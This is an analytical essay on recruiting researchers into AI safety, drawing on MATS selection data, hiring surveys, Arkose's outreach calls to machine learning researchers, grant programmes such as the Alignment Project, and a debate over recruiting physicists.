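Supporters of targeted recruitment can start from the same premise. In a pool that is one standard deviation weaker, only 0.4 people per thousand are as good as the top 1% of the original pool. If so few people matter, it makes sense to identify them individually and spend hours persuading each one. Established researchers are also easier to judge, because they have track records. In MATS's data, reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records were the strongest single predictor of whether fellows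 in cohorts 8 and 9 went on to publish.

The figure of 0.4 holds only if the weaker pool is no more varied than the original. If its spread is 50% larger, it contains 13 such people per thousand, compared with ten in the original pool, even though its average is still one standard deviation lower. A large public audience is probably more varied than a list of conference authors, but nobody has measured by how much. Broad outreach may therefore still be worthwhile despite a lower average, if the aim is to find a few exceptional people and the fellowship can recognise them when they apply.

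### How accurate is selection?

The best public evidence is a set of unsigned MATS web pages, dated 10 May 2026, comparing information from applications with mentors' later ratings of fellows. Some of the summaries disagree with the tables. According to the text of MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application features explained less than 25% of the variation in ratings, but the page's table gives a higher share for two of the three cohorts. An overview, MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, lists only 37 and 58 fellows for two cohorts where the table has 57 and 67. The table's figures are below, and the last column shows the accuracy they imply, which is the square root of the share explained.

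| Cohort | Fellows | Variation in ratings explained | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 0.28 |
| 8 | 67 | 34% | 0.58 |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | 0.51 |

At face value, the accuracy of 0.5 in the worked example is about right. But MATS fitted and tested the model on the same fellows, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. The model apparently used five features for cohort 7 and nine for the others. With so few fellows, the same number of random features would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation by chance. The usual statistical adjustment for this lowers the share of variation explained to roughly zero, 23% and 12%, or accuracies of 0, 0.48 and 0.34.

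Reviewers' judgements did better than a simple automated count. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* reports that human scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation explained 16% of the variation in cohort 8 and 18% in cohort 9. Counts of skills that a language model found in the applicants' CVs explained 5% and 6%. This doesn't show that people judge better than the process now in use, because the 2026 process turned such counts into fuller scores, which MATS had not recalculated for the older cohorts.

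MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that higher scores on a timed coding test predicted admission but did not predict higher ratings from mentors. In the three cohorts, a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 71%, 70% and 78% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Among the people admitted, the correlation between test scores and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The analysis concludes that MATS should drop the test from its scoring or give it less weight.

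Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure too. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the programme's mission. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* attributes 60% to 69% of the variation across those four scores to a single overall impression. Mentors apparently give a fellow they like higher scores on everything. If the ratings are partly noise, they lower the measured accuracy of even a good selection method. They are also on a ten-point scale, which can't show that one fellow's work was worth fifty times another's.

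### Data on admitted people make selection look worse than it is

These studies include only people who were admitted, which hides much of the effect of selection. A reader commenting on an article about a student programme at Yale compared this to professional basketball. Teams are right to look for tall people, even though height has little to do with pay among NBA players. Nearly all of those players are tall, and the short ones who made it are unusually good at something else.

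Statisticians call the first part of this range restriction. In the worked example, the correlation between score and performance is 0.5 among all 1,000 applicants but only 0.21 among the 50 who get in, because their scores vary so little. A programme that checked only its own fellows would find that scores explained 4% of the variation in performance, compared with 25% among all applicants.

In *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, MATS compared its overall application score with results on a five-hour research engineering task that Anthropic and OpenAI set for applicants to a stream they run jointly. Among the 87 people who completed the task, there was almost no correlation between the two (0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.26). But all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection. A score with an accuracy of 0.5 among all applicants could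 easily produce a correlation within that interval after that selection, so the result is a poor guide to how well the score works on the whole pool.

Other MATS data also show a difference between the whole pool and the applicants who passed screening. Among all applicants for empirical research in summer 2026, someone whom a mentor ranked had a higher application score than someone whom no mentor ranked 82% of the time. Among those who had passed the screening on that score, the figure was 68%. The 82% figure is partly circular, because mentors never saw most people with low scores. Both figures measure who was picked, not how well they did later.

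*Continuous and monetary utility* gives a correction for range restriction. If scores vary 1.4 times as much among applicants as among fellows, a correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.34. This correction alone can't explain the coding test's results, because it makes positive correlations larger but leaves zero at zero and negative ones negative. But as in the second half of the basketball comparison, a weak coder who got into MATS must have had something else to recommend them that mentors would value, such as an unusually good research record. This could produce a zero or negative correlation among fellows even if coding ability helps. The evidence suggests that the test doesn't help MATS rank people who are good enough to be admitted. It could still be useful for turning away people who can't program, and a wider pool would contain more of them.

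One small result is weak evidence for this. In 2026, 14 people reached the mentors because of their coding scores, though their overall scores were too low. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced on their overall scores. Again, this measures mentors' preferences, not fellows' performance.

The Yale programme, an introductory course on effective altruism, had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its organisers, Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside, noticed that some of the keenest members had barely got in. In four rounds, the correlations between applicants' interview scores and their later involvement in the group were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. McCurdy and Woodside tentatively decided to stop ranking applicants and admit everyone above a basic standard, space permitting.

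Readers objected that the data left out everyone the group had rejected. The organisers answered that few people were left out, since in the two spring rounds they had interviewed only 22 people for about 15 places. That is a good answer, because an accuracy of 0.5 would still have produced a correlation of about 0.37 among those accepted, and the organisers found −0.23 and 0.01. With so few people, chance could hide a modest accuracy, but the interviews probably weren't very accurate. However, the result concerns enthusiasm for a student club, and a fellowship choosing researchers has more evidence to use, including code and papers.

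### How much can anyone tell about a newcomer?

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) that people give up too easily after a rejection. Applications contain little information, and reviewers read them quickly. Chan mentions a round of doctoral admissions at Berkeley where reviewers were expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. The skills that matter most, such as choosing good questions and managing a project, don't appear on a CV. Interviews partly measure interview skill and whether the candidate has seen a similar problem before. People also improve, so a correct assessment can go out of date. Beth Barnes, who was then running an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, added that a manager usually wants to know how fast someone will grow, which is harder to judge than what they can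 do now.

Someone at a 2015 workshop told Chan that he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety, and OpenAI later turned him down for internships twice without an interview. Such stories show that selectors make mistakes, but not how often, because the people who tell them are the ones who succeeded anyway and nobody collects stories about correct rejections.

The post also includes an anonymous senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior people who were already motivated by AI safety and whom the researcher had met before 2021. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed at the time, on a ten-point scale, and then rated the person's promise now. The two ratings were almost the same on average, but the differences between them had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large when most of the ratings were between five and eight. The correlation between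 first impression and later view would be about 0.35 if each set of ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, and about 0.58 if each had a standard deviation of 1.5. The two people who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, probably already knowing how some of these careers had gone, which tends to make first impressions look more accurate than they were.

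An accuracy of around 0.5 leaves a lot to luck. If two panels, each with that accuracy and with independent errors, chose 50 fellows from the same 1,000 applicants, only about six people would be on both lists. Scientific reviewing is only somewhat less erratic. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and Arbuzov reports that about half of the papers one committee accepted were not accepted by the other. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a first-person account of applying in 2026 with no machine learning experience on a CV. Eight of the nine MATS streams rejected the applicant, who still received an offer. Those eight rejections were not necessarily mistakes, because different mentors want different things.

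MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tried adding coding scores, AI safety experience and a test of research taste to the main application score, but none clearly improved its prediction of whom mentors would rank. MATS's analysis concludes that applications can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the top fifth is largely guesswork. If that is right, a fellowship can cope with many plainly unsuitable applicants because it can screen them out easily. Broad outreach is more likely to lower the quality of those admitted when it attracts people who look nearly as good on paper as the usual applicants but aren't nearly as good in practice.

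## Does the field lack applicants, or people to train them?

Broad outreach is more useful if fellowships have empty places, or could quickly add places for good applicants, than if newcomers can only displace other applicants. Much of the dispute over recruitment therefore depends on whether AI safety lacks people who want to do research or people who can supervise them.

In the earlier heavy-tailed example, 50 fellows chosen from 1,000 applicants are worth as much as 185 average applicants. Doubling the number of equally good applicants raises this to 226, a gain of 41. Doubling the number of places instead would raise it to 297, a gain of 112, if the new mentors were as good as the old ones.

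Places also cost far more. At the illustrative price of $50,000 each, another 50 would cost $2.5 million, so a $160,000 video would be better value if it really brought in a thousand good applicants. But a funder can't add places if nobody is available to supervise the fellows.

### Applicants and places

MATS received 2,210 completed applications for cohort 10 in summer 2026, up from 1,184 for cohort 6, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). Cohorts 7, 8 and 9 received 878, 1,454 and 1,296. MATS had about 120 places in summer 2026, or one for every 18 applications. About 26% of the applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), which leaves about 1,630 first-timers.

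MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants in summer 2026, and several other fellowships are harder to get into. Pivotal, which runs one of them, estimates that similar programmes accept 1% to 5% of applicants and that its own rate is typically around 3%. A field-builder who reviewed the talent pipeline in April 2026 found that many fellowships accepted fewer than 3%, based on research that was still unpublished.

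These rates make the competition look fiercer than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Suppose 5,000 people each send six applications to fellowships that have 1,000 places between them. The fellowships accept 3.3% of applications, but 20% of the people get a place. Weak applicants also end up in more pools than strong ones, who stop applying once they get in. Still, some mentors have publicly praised their applicants, so the pools can't consist mainly of weak people who keep reapplying.

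In April 2026, field-builders announcing a new programme for generalists estimated that more than 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. Acceptance rates below 3% are unlikely to be typical of these fellowships, because filling that many places would then take at least 67,000 applications, or over 3,000 per fellowship. Many of the fellows are probably in larger, less selective programmes such as SPAR, a part-time, remote programme that accepted about 300 people in one recent round.

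MATS says 80% of its pre-2025 alumni found safety work. If 2,000 fellows did so at the same rate, the field would gain 1,600 people in a year. McAleese counted 1,100 people in the field in 2025, and his growth rates implied 300 to 400 more by the end of 2026. The gap between 1,600 and 400 is overstated, because his count misses many academics and some people do several fellowships, but it is still large enough that many fellows will probably struggle to find a job in the field.

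### What employers are short of

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS about what was holding their organisations back. They worked at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. He found that many talented juniors were entering the field, but technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the mentoring gets worse. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on references from colleagues who have worked with the candidate. Beginners can't easily get such a reference without a job or a fellowship.

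There were exceptions. Some large organisations had the capacity to take more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them. AI companies also tended to use their own engineers, who already knew the systems, to fill jobs that involve putting safety methods into products.

The study summarises impressions and doesn't report how many interviewees held each view. MATS chose the organisations, and few of the interviews concerned governance. MATS runs fellowships and ended the report by asking for donations, so it has an interest in the finding that fellowships are an important route to a job. The finding that supervisors are in short supply is less convenient for MATS, since it means some of its graduates will have trouble getting hired.

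BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly reports that hiring managers in research, policy and communications said they had trouble finding people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. They would accept a strong record in similar work elsewhere in place of years of AI safety experience. BlueDot recommends its own course to people with that background as a way to learn about the field.

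Job advertisements suggest the same. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. But if senior jobs take longer to fill, a snapshot exaggerates their share, because vacancies that stay open longer are more likely to be counted. Many of the jobs with senior titles, such as chief of staff, were also not research posts.

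Experience may matter less outside technical research. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey that Barnes and Benjamin Todd carried out for 80,000 Hours. Several of the 38 leaders who replied said that talent or one to three years of relevant experience, plus a course or fellowship, could be enough for jobs outside technical research.

### What changed after 2024

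MATS had already done a similar study in the winter and spring of 2024, when yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts. They wanted to check the common claim that a lack of research leaders was mainly what held the field back. They sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, connectors come up with new lines of research, and amplifiers manage people and projects.

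| | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterators | Most wanted by nearly every kind of organisation | Still strongly preferred, but employers expect AI to do much of their work |
| Connectors | Little demand, except for people with a strong record | Most technical organisations interviewed expect them to become more valuable within two years |
| Amplifiers | Wanted mainly by organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing demand, especially in governance |
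| Shortage of research leaders | Partly true, mainly at mid-sized organisations | A major bottleneck for technical organisations |

The shortage of supervisors seems to have spread, but the two studies used different samples and neither counted how many people gave each answer. There were also signs of the shortage in 2024. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, commented that managers were the team's most important hires and that a lack of managers would probably limit its growth. One of the 2024 interviewers replied that a good manager lets a team add five to ten more iterators. By that estimate, an experienced research manager is worth several juniors to a growing organisation, even if the manager is not an outstanding researcher.

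Funders who spoke to yams and colleagues said they already had plenty of talented applicants for independent research grants, but wanted more proposals on a few established topics and fewer speculative new ones.

### Is mentoring really the limit?

MATS has had more would-be mentors than it could use. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to mentor a total of 223 fellows, but MATS planned to take only 80 fellows. Twelve outside advisers rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least seven out of ten, and some between five and seven to keep a range of research topics. It set these cut-offs partly to fit the 80 places, so the supply of willing mentors did not determine the size of the programme. By the winter 2026 round, MATS was accepting only 27% of mentor applicants, Ryan Kidd reported in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025).

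This is compatible with what employers say. A mentor who can spare a few hours a week for one programme may have no time to manage another employee for years. Some volunteers may also be poor mentors, though it's unlikely that all the ones MATS turned away were. Fellowships could probably grow with more money and staff, and MATS has started to run three a year to expand capacity. But if employers don't grow too, larger fellowships will produce more graduates for the same number of jobs.

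Kidd's answer is to encourage more people to found organisations and to work in field-building, as he does. One reply was that large employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind could already absorb many more people, if growth were all that mattered. Another was that founders have to make hard judgements without a mentor, so they usually need experience in the field first. If that is right, new organisations will compete with existing ones for senior people.

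A MATS fellow suggested avoiding the need for mentors by offering cash prizes, open to anyone, for answers to research questions. An experienced mentor replied that checking entries would take so much time that mentoring would produce more research per hour. Another reader wanted to do alignment research but couldn't afford to work for nine months on the chance of a prize.

### Beginners or senior people?

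One conclusion is that the field should replace outreach to beginners with recruitment of experienced researchers. The field-builders who estimated 2,000 to 2,500 fellows thought additional researchers were bringing smaller returns, especially outside the top 10%. An experienced researcher from another field can also become useful much sooner than a student. yams and colleagues found that an iterator hired from outside AI safety might need six months or more to learn the subject.

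However, some juniors later become supervisors themselves. Suppose each senior researcher trains three juniors over four years, and half of them stay and become senior. The number of seniors then grows two and a half times in four years, or about 26% a year. On these invented figures, a shortage of mentors slows the field's growth but doesn't stop it, and recruiting a senior researcher now lets the field grow from a larger base.

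Growing faster than this could also mean that newcomers learn less from the people already there. Some readers of Kidd's post complained that many MATS fellows no longer understood or cared why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disputed this. Someone who attended both cohort 4 and cohort 8 thought most fellows in cohort 8 were very concerned about the threat, but had met some who seemed never to have thought about it.

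There are also good arguments for continuing to recruit widely. The April 2026 review found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so a good applicant to one of them fills a place that would otherwise stay empty. If 3% of applicants meet a fellowship's standard and it has 30 places left, another thousand similar applicants would add 30 fellows. However, the review doesn't report how many places are empty or assess whether the fellowships' standards are sensible.

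Chance also plays a large part in who gets rejected, because selection is fairly inaccurate. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, half as many as it made offers to. Some rejected applicants will give up on the field, and their rejection letters often don't help. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* examined letters from over 20 organisations and found that almost all said to reapply, while nearly half recommended BlueDot, whose courses many strong applicants have already taken. ML4Good does better, with seven versions of its letter, including one that invites overqualified applicants to teach. The article favours programmes passing applicants they narrowly reject directly to one another, but doubts that they trust each other's judgement enough.

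The loss of good applicants is a reason to add places or improve these handovers. It is a weak reason for more publicity, which would also lead to more rejections.

A wide audience includes senior people too. In a comment on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a mid-career generalist at a traditional grantmaking organisation said a LinkedIn advertisement for a job at Coefficient Giving prompted them to contact a college classmate who worked there. They didn't get the job, but the classmate sent them career advice links and kept in touch, and they later completed a BlueDot course. The advertisement wouldn't have been enough without the classmate, though, and a job advertisement on LinkedIn reaches an older audience than most YouTube videos do.

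### If AI does the junior work

Employers told MATS that AI was already changing which people they needed. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and teams were moving towards agents that build whole software features. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they could spot badly designed code, which juniors often accepted and others then had to rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people who could choose good research questions and direct AI systems.

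That forecast is a problem for outreach to students. Respondents to the 2020 Open Phil survey seem to have taken two to four years from first hearing of the ideas to being noticed by an adviser. A student who first hears of AI safety from a video in late 2026 might therefore start looking for work between 2028 and 2030, when many of the jobs that beginners now do may be gone. The change could come sooner, because AI agents have improved considerably since the interviews. Asked by a reader how far to trust the new predictions, Teichman replied that, if the past was any guide, they were "directionally correct, but subject to change". He added that MATS had not formally assessed how accurate the 2024 report had proved.

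AI could also make up for some of the shortage of mentors. A student who works in mental health and runs alignment experiments on home hardware wrote that, without a mentor, AI systems had helped in some ways, especially by giving quick feedback, summarising the literature and helping to improve ideas for experiments. The student didn't consider them a replacement for a mentor. Employers will also need people who can spot errors in AI systems' work, and engineers now mostly learn to do that in the junior jobs that employers expect to cut.

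## Has direct recruitment of machine learning researchers worked?

If AI safety is short of supervisors, a machine learning professor may be a more useful recruit than another student. Professors already know how to run experiments and train doctoral students. They also have a salary, a lab and a research group, so they don't need a fellowship place or a job at a safety organisation. Their colleagues also notice what they work on. Arkose, the nonprofit that emailed machine learning researchers to offer them calls, thought academics were uniquely well placed to do safety research with little or no support from the field, but that this was a lot to ask without dedicated funding.

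All of this depends on the professor agreeing to change subject, and recruiters have rarely measured how often that happens.

### Which groups field leaders wanted

In 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of effective altruism leaders, sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and 19 replied. They asked whether the field should do more or less outreach to various groups, assuming the outreach was good and allowing for how hard each group was to reach. According to Justen, Base and Li, who analysed the replies, information security experts came first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning.

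Only the first place in the ranking looks reliable. The 11 respondents who did technical work rated security experts level with doctoral students, and the 11 who did governance work rated security experts first (three people did both). But both groups rated serving policymakers at least as highly as academics, which is hard to reconcile with academics coming second overall. Justen and colleagues warned that people had answered quickly and that the sample was best understood as experts whom experienced staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism knew well. The survey is also three years old, and it measured which recruits these experts wanted without testing whether anyone could recruit them.

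### Ninety-seven interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, had already tried the arguments on machine learning researchers, interviewing 97 of them in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, another major machine learning conference, and found the other five through recommendations. About two-thirds were in academia, and the median age was 30. The 11 interviews published as *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Gates paid the participants. The invitation described a study of how researchers see the future of AI and, as Gates told a reader, didn't mention AI safety. Very few people replied, so the sample leaned towards friendly people even though Gates had invited people at random.

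Most interviewees (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates asked what they thought of the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people shutting them off. Interviewees were split on both. Some thought that ordinary AI development would solve the problem or that testing would catch it, and others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too.

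Of the 55 people who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more first, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. The share of the whole group who were interested is probably lower, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments.

Gates contacted the interviewees again five to six months later, and 95% responded. 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had caused them to do something new at work. This suggests that some of the interviews may have changed what people did, though there was no comparison group and the new actions could have been small. The high response rate still makes this better evidence than most programmes have.

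Recruiters would like to know in advance which researchers are worth an hour of their time. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, looked for patterns in the interviews and described the attempt as "a messy process". For example, the results for deep learning researchers depended on how the team identified their specialism. Most interviewees who said they worked on deep learning never accepted the first argument, but 65% of the interviewees whom the team classified as deep learning researchers from their websites and Google Scholar profiles accepted it.

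Career stage may be a better guide. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that in a large 2022 survey of the field, researchers with five years' experience or less were more worried about advanced AI than senior ones. Marius Hobbhahn, who talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety before founding Apollo Research, had the same impression. If that pattern holds, the senior researchers AI safety most needs are also the hardest to persuade.

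### What Arkose achieved

Gates went on to found Arkose and conducted 153 of its first 223 calls. The people who spoke with Arkose, unlike Gates's interviewees, had chosen to talk about AI safety. Researchers with papers at three leading conferences, whom Arkose had emailed directly, accounted for 179 of its 311 calls. Most participants (96%) had only one call. After their calls, 114 people set themselves goals, which Arkose followed up on.

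Straight after the call, 52% of participants filled in a feedback form, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to. The share would be 89% if everyone who skipped the form would also have said the call accelerated their involvement.

The size of the effect matters more than the percentage. After 223 calls, Arkose reported that the most common answer, given by 42 of 115 respondents, was that the call had sped up their involvement by one to three months. Taken literally, this means they expected to get involved anyway, but later. Three others reported a change of direction too large to measure in months.

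These were also forecasts, which people made minutes after a friendly conversation, and "involvement" could mean anything from reading two papers to redirecting a laboratory. Arkose sent another form after six months, but only 12 people had answered it at that point. Five of them had applied for jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. A reader later asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes and publications. Arkose answered that privacy made it hard to share individual successes, and posted a graph of replies to the six-month form. A count of participants who had since published on AI safety would have been more useful without identifying anyone.

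A few people found the calls actively unhelpful. Arkose thought such cases were rare and offered to describe them on request.

Arkose cost about $25,000 a month to run, so its 311 calls over eighteen months cost roughly $1,450 each, including the website and everything else it did. At the earlier illustrative figure of $333,000 for each researcher a fellowship adds, Arkose would match a fellowship if one call in 230 produced an additional researcher, or one or two researchers from all 311 calls. Because so few would be enough, the lack of proof seems a poor reason to assume Arkose failed. But a funder who had to choose between Arkose and a fellowship with hundreds of known alumni could reasonably have wanted evidence of those one or two people.

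### Why it closed

Arkose started with $683,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023. By 2025 it needed $200,000 to continue for another year, in which it expected to make 300 to 800 more calls. Arkose wrote that several funders had told it that it was just short of their standard. It applied to every major funder of this kind of work, got little or no feedback, and shut down.

In an earlier appeal, Arkose had listed three ways it might fail, which are probably the best guide to what funders were thinking. First, there might be too few people to call. Response rates to its emails had fallen from 2.9% to 1.7%, partly because it had ranked its contacts in late 2023 and written to the most promising first. Its new director also worked in Britain, which left fewer convenient hours for calls with Americans. Second, one call might not be enough to make someone in mid-career change their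 research. Third, the field might not be short of researchers, or might be short only of exceptional ones.

One result after the change of director was encouraging. Of 38 people who gave feedback after a call with Victoria Brook, who took over from Gates, 76% said it had accelerated their involvement, and 79% had said the same about calls with Gates. Either the method doesn't depend on Gates, who invented it, or people give similar answers on such forms regardless of who calls them.

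### Could conversation empty the AI companies?

One behavioural scientist proposed a much bigger effort, in which recruiters would talk to capabilities researchers, the people who make AI systems more powerful, one at a time and persuade them to switch to safety. Each recruit would help mentor the next, until most of the world's AI researchers worked on safety or someone had solved the alignment problem. The movement would also try to make capabilities research less prestigious, just as jobs at fossil fuel companies have lost prestige despite high pay.

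A critic whom the proposer had emailed thought the plan could not work and might do harm. More than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS in 2019, and counting engineers there were hundreds of thousands to persuade, most of whom were well paid and enjoyed their work. Some prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced. An organised campaign of private persuasion could strike researchers as weird or even unethical, and it might give reckless people the idea of racing to build advanced AI. Arkose also had trouble getting researchers to talk at all. At its response rate of 2.3%, emailing 10,000 researchers would bring about 230 replies.

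The critic also questioned whether it matters that a recruit comes from capabilities research. Suppose that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people in a field, so that each doubling brings the same amount of progress. If 100 people move from a capabilities field of 100,000 to a safety field of 1,000, safety gains ln(1,100/1,000), or 0.095, and capabilities lose ln(100,000/99,900), or 0.001. Nearly all the benefit comes from adding people to safety, so recruiters should seek whichever people yield the most safety research per hour of recruiting. The critic mentioned talented students as one such group.

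A collaborator on the proposal replied that fewer than 1,000 people are really pushing general capabilities forward. If each field had 1,000 people, capabilities would lose 0.105 from the same move, slightly more than safety would gain, so targeting those few people would make sense. This assumes their employers wouldn't replace them, but they probably would, given how much money AI companies have for hiring.

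### Why an interested professor might not switch

Academics' suspicion of AI safety used to be a large obstacle to recruitment. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that academics regarded the field as they would someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety research a very hot topic in computer science departments, with no shortage of students.

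The remaining obstacles are more practical. Companies keep their best models closed, and David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the state of the art, though some company employees report having little more access than academics do. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no university can afford. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary for technical staff at OpenAI. So someone who becomes interested in AI safety at a university has good reasons to leave. If they do, the field still gains a researcher, but not a professor who would have trained others.

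Publishing is another difficulty. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which Hobbhahn compares to three years elsewhere. According to Transformer, people who expect human-level AI within a few years often see writing papers as a waste of time, and many post their results on forums or preprint servers. Academics can post preprints too, but their students need conference papers to get jobs, so a professor who joins a line of research published mainly on a forum may be asking those students to take a risk. Academics already working on related questions also complain that newcomers from AI safety reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with the conferences where those methods appeared.

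In a 2021 survey by the nonprofit AI Safety Support, academics asked for reading lists, overviews and project ideas more often than people in industry did, and were less concerned about funding. Only about 30 academics answered, and an organiser estimated that half of all respondents came from Robert Miles's YouTube audience. But the result fits what Gates heard from the 13 potentially interested researchers, who wanted a concrete problem that suited their skills. However, Saphra and a co-author wrote in 2024 that some academics had taken up interpretability work because students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to.

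### Paying academics instead of persuading them

The largest current attempt to recruit academics relies on grants. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. Its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, invited researchers from fields that "may have never considered this topic before". The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and that total funding is £27 million. Grants can reach £1 million, the institute says. If the first round used the whole sum, the average grant was £450,000, more than twice what Arkose needed for a year.

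Some of the winners are people a targeted recruiter would especially want. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein, a physicist at Stanford, and her colleague Surya Ganguli are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. Three research leaders at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen won two years of funding for a group of five to work full-time on whether models can tell when someone is testing them (ELLIS Institute, 2026).

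Grants address several of the obstacles at once, since they pay for computing and staff and let academics stay in their current jobs. Funders also don't have to get strangers to answer emails, because interested researchers apply. But an open call attracts existing specialists as well as newcomers. For example, one grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. The Institute hasn't said how many of the 60 teams were new to the subject, so the number of people its grants brought into the field is unknown. Most of the results are still to come. A smaller programme, the AI Safety Fund, gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, including the California Institute of Technology, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

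Workshops reach researchers who are already travelling to conferences. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, held one just before NeurIPS in December 2025 that drew over 300 researchers, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* reports that FAR.AI's Singapore event the same year drew over 150 people from academia, industry and government. Another workshop followed in Seoul in July 2026. FAR.AI publishes the attendance, the talks and professors' warm praise for these events, but not how many attendees began safety research afterwards.

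### Machine learning researchers or physicists?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the field has been recruiting the wrong people. His *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most alignment research to a drunk looking for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on getting a model to reveal what it knows even if something has tampered with the sensors that people rely on. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and produces some modest results. Funders can see Bob's results but can't easily tell whether they matter, so he stays, and over time the field fills with researchers like him.

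He proposes recruiting people who can make progress on Alice's kind of problem, which he thinks takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He explained in the comments that he meant physicists' large stock of applied mathematics more than their raw intelligence, because people usually first make progress on a hard problem by borrowing a tool from a similar one. He thinks a doctorate in machine learning doesn't provide that background. By his reasoning, a list of NeurIPS authors is the wrong place to look for recruits, though his alternative is just as targeted. He would also keep the physicists in a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they don't drift towards easier work.

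Wentworth blamed the problem on student effective altruism clubs, but MATS's account of where its applicants come from contradicts this. About a year later, Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, made a similar criticism in a harsh review of *The Field of AI Alignment*, saying that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Kwa's main objection was that much of what Wentworth calls looking under the streetlight is sensible, because researchers should favour problems they can make progress on. He read most of the essay as a complaint that other people don't share Wentworth's taste for physics-style research. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, from the organisers of LessWrong's annual review, listed Kwa's response as one of the most interesting.

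Other readers challenged the idea that anyone knows which problems are the hard ones. One wrote that theorists list different problems, so a brilliant physicist could spend years on an irrelevant one. Another pointed out that many academics dismissed the early GPT models as a sideshow, but scaling them up turned out to matter enormously. People could be underestimating interpretability in the same way. Wentworth partly agreed, and wrote that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expects.

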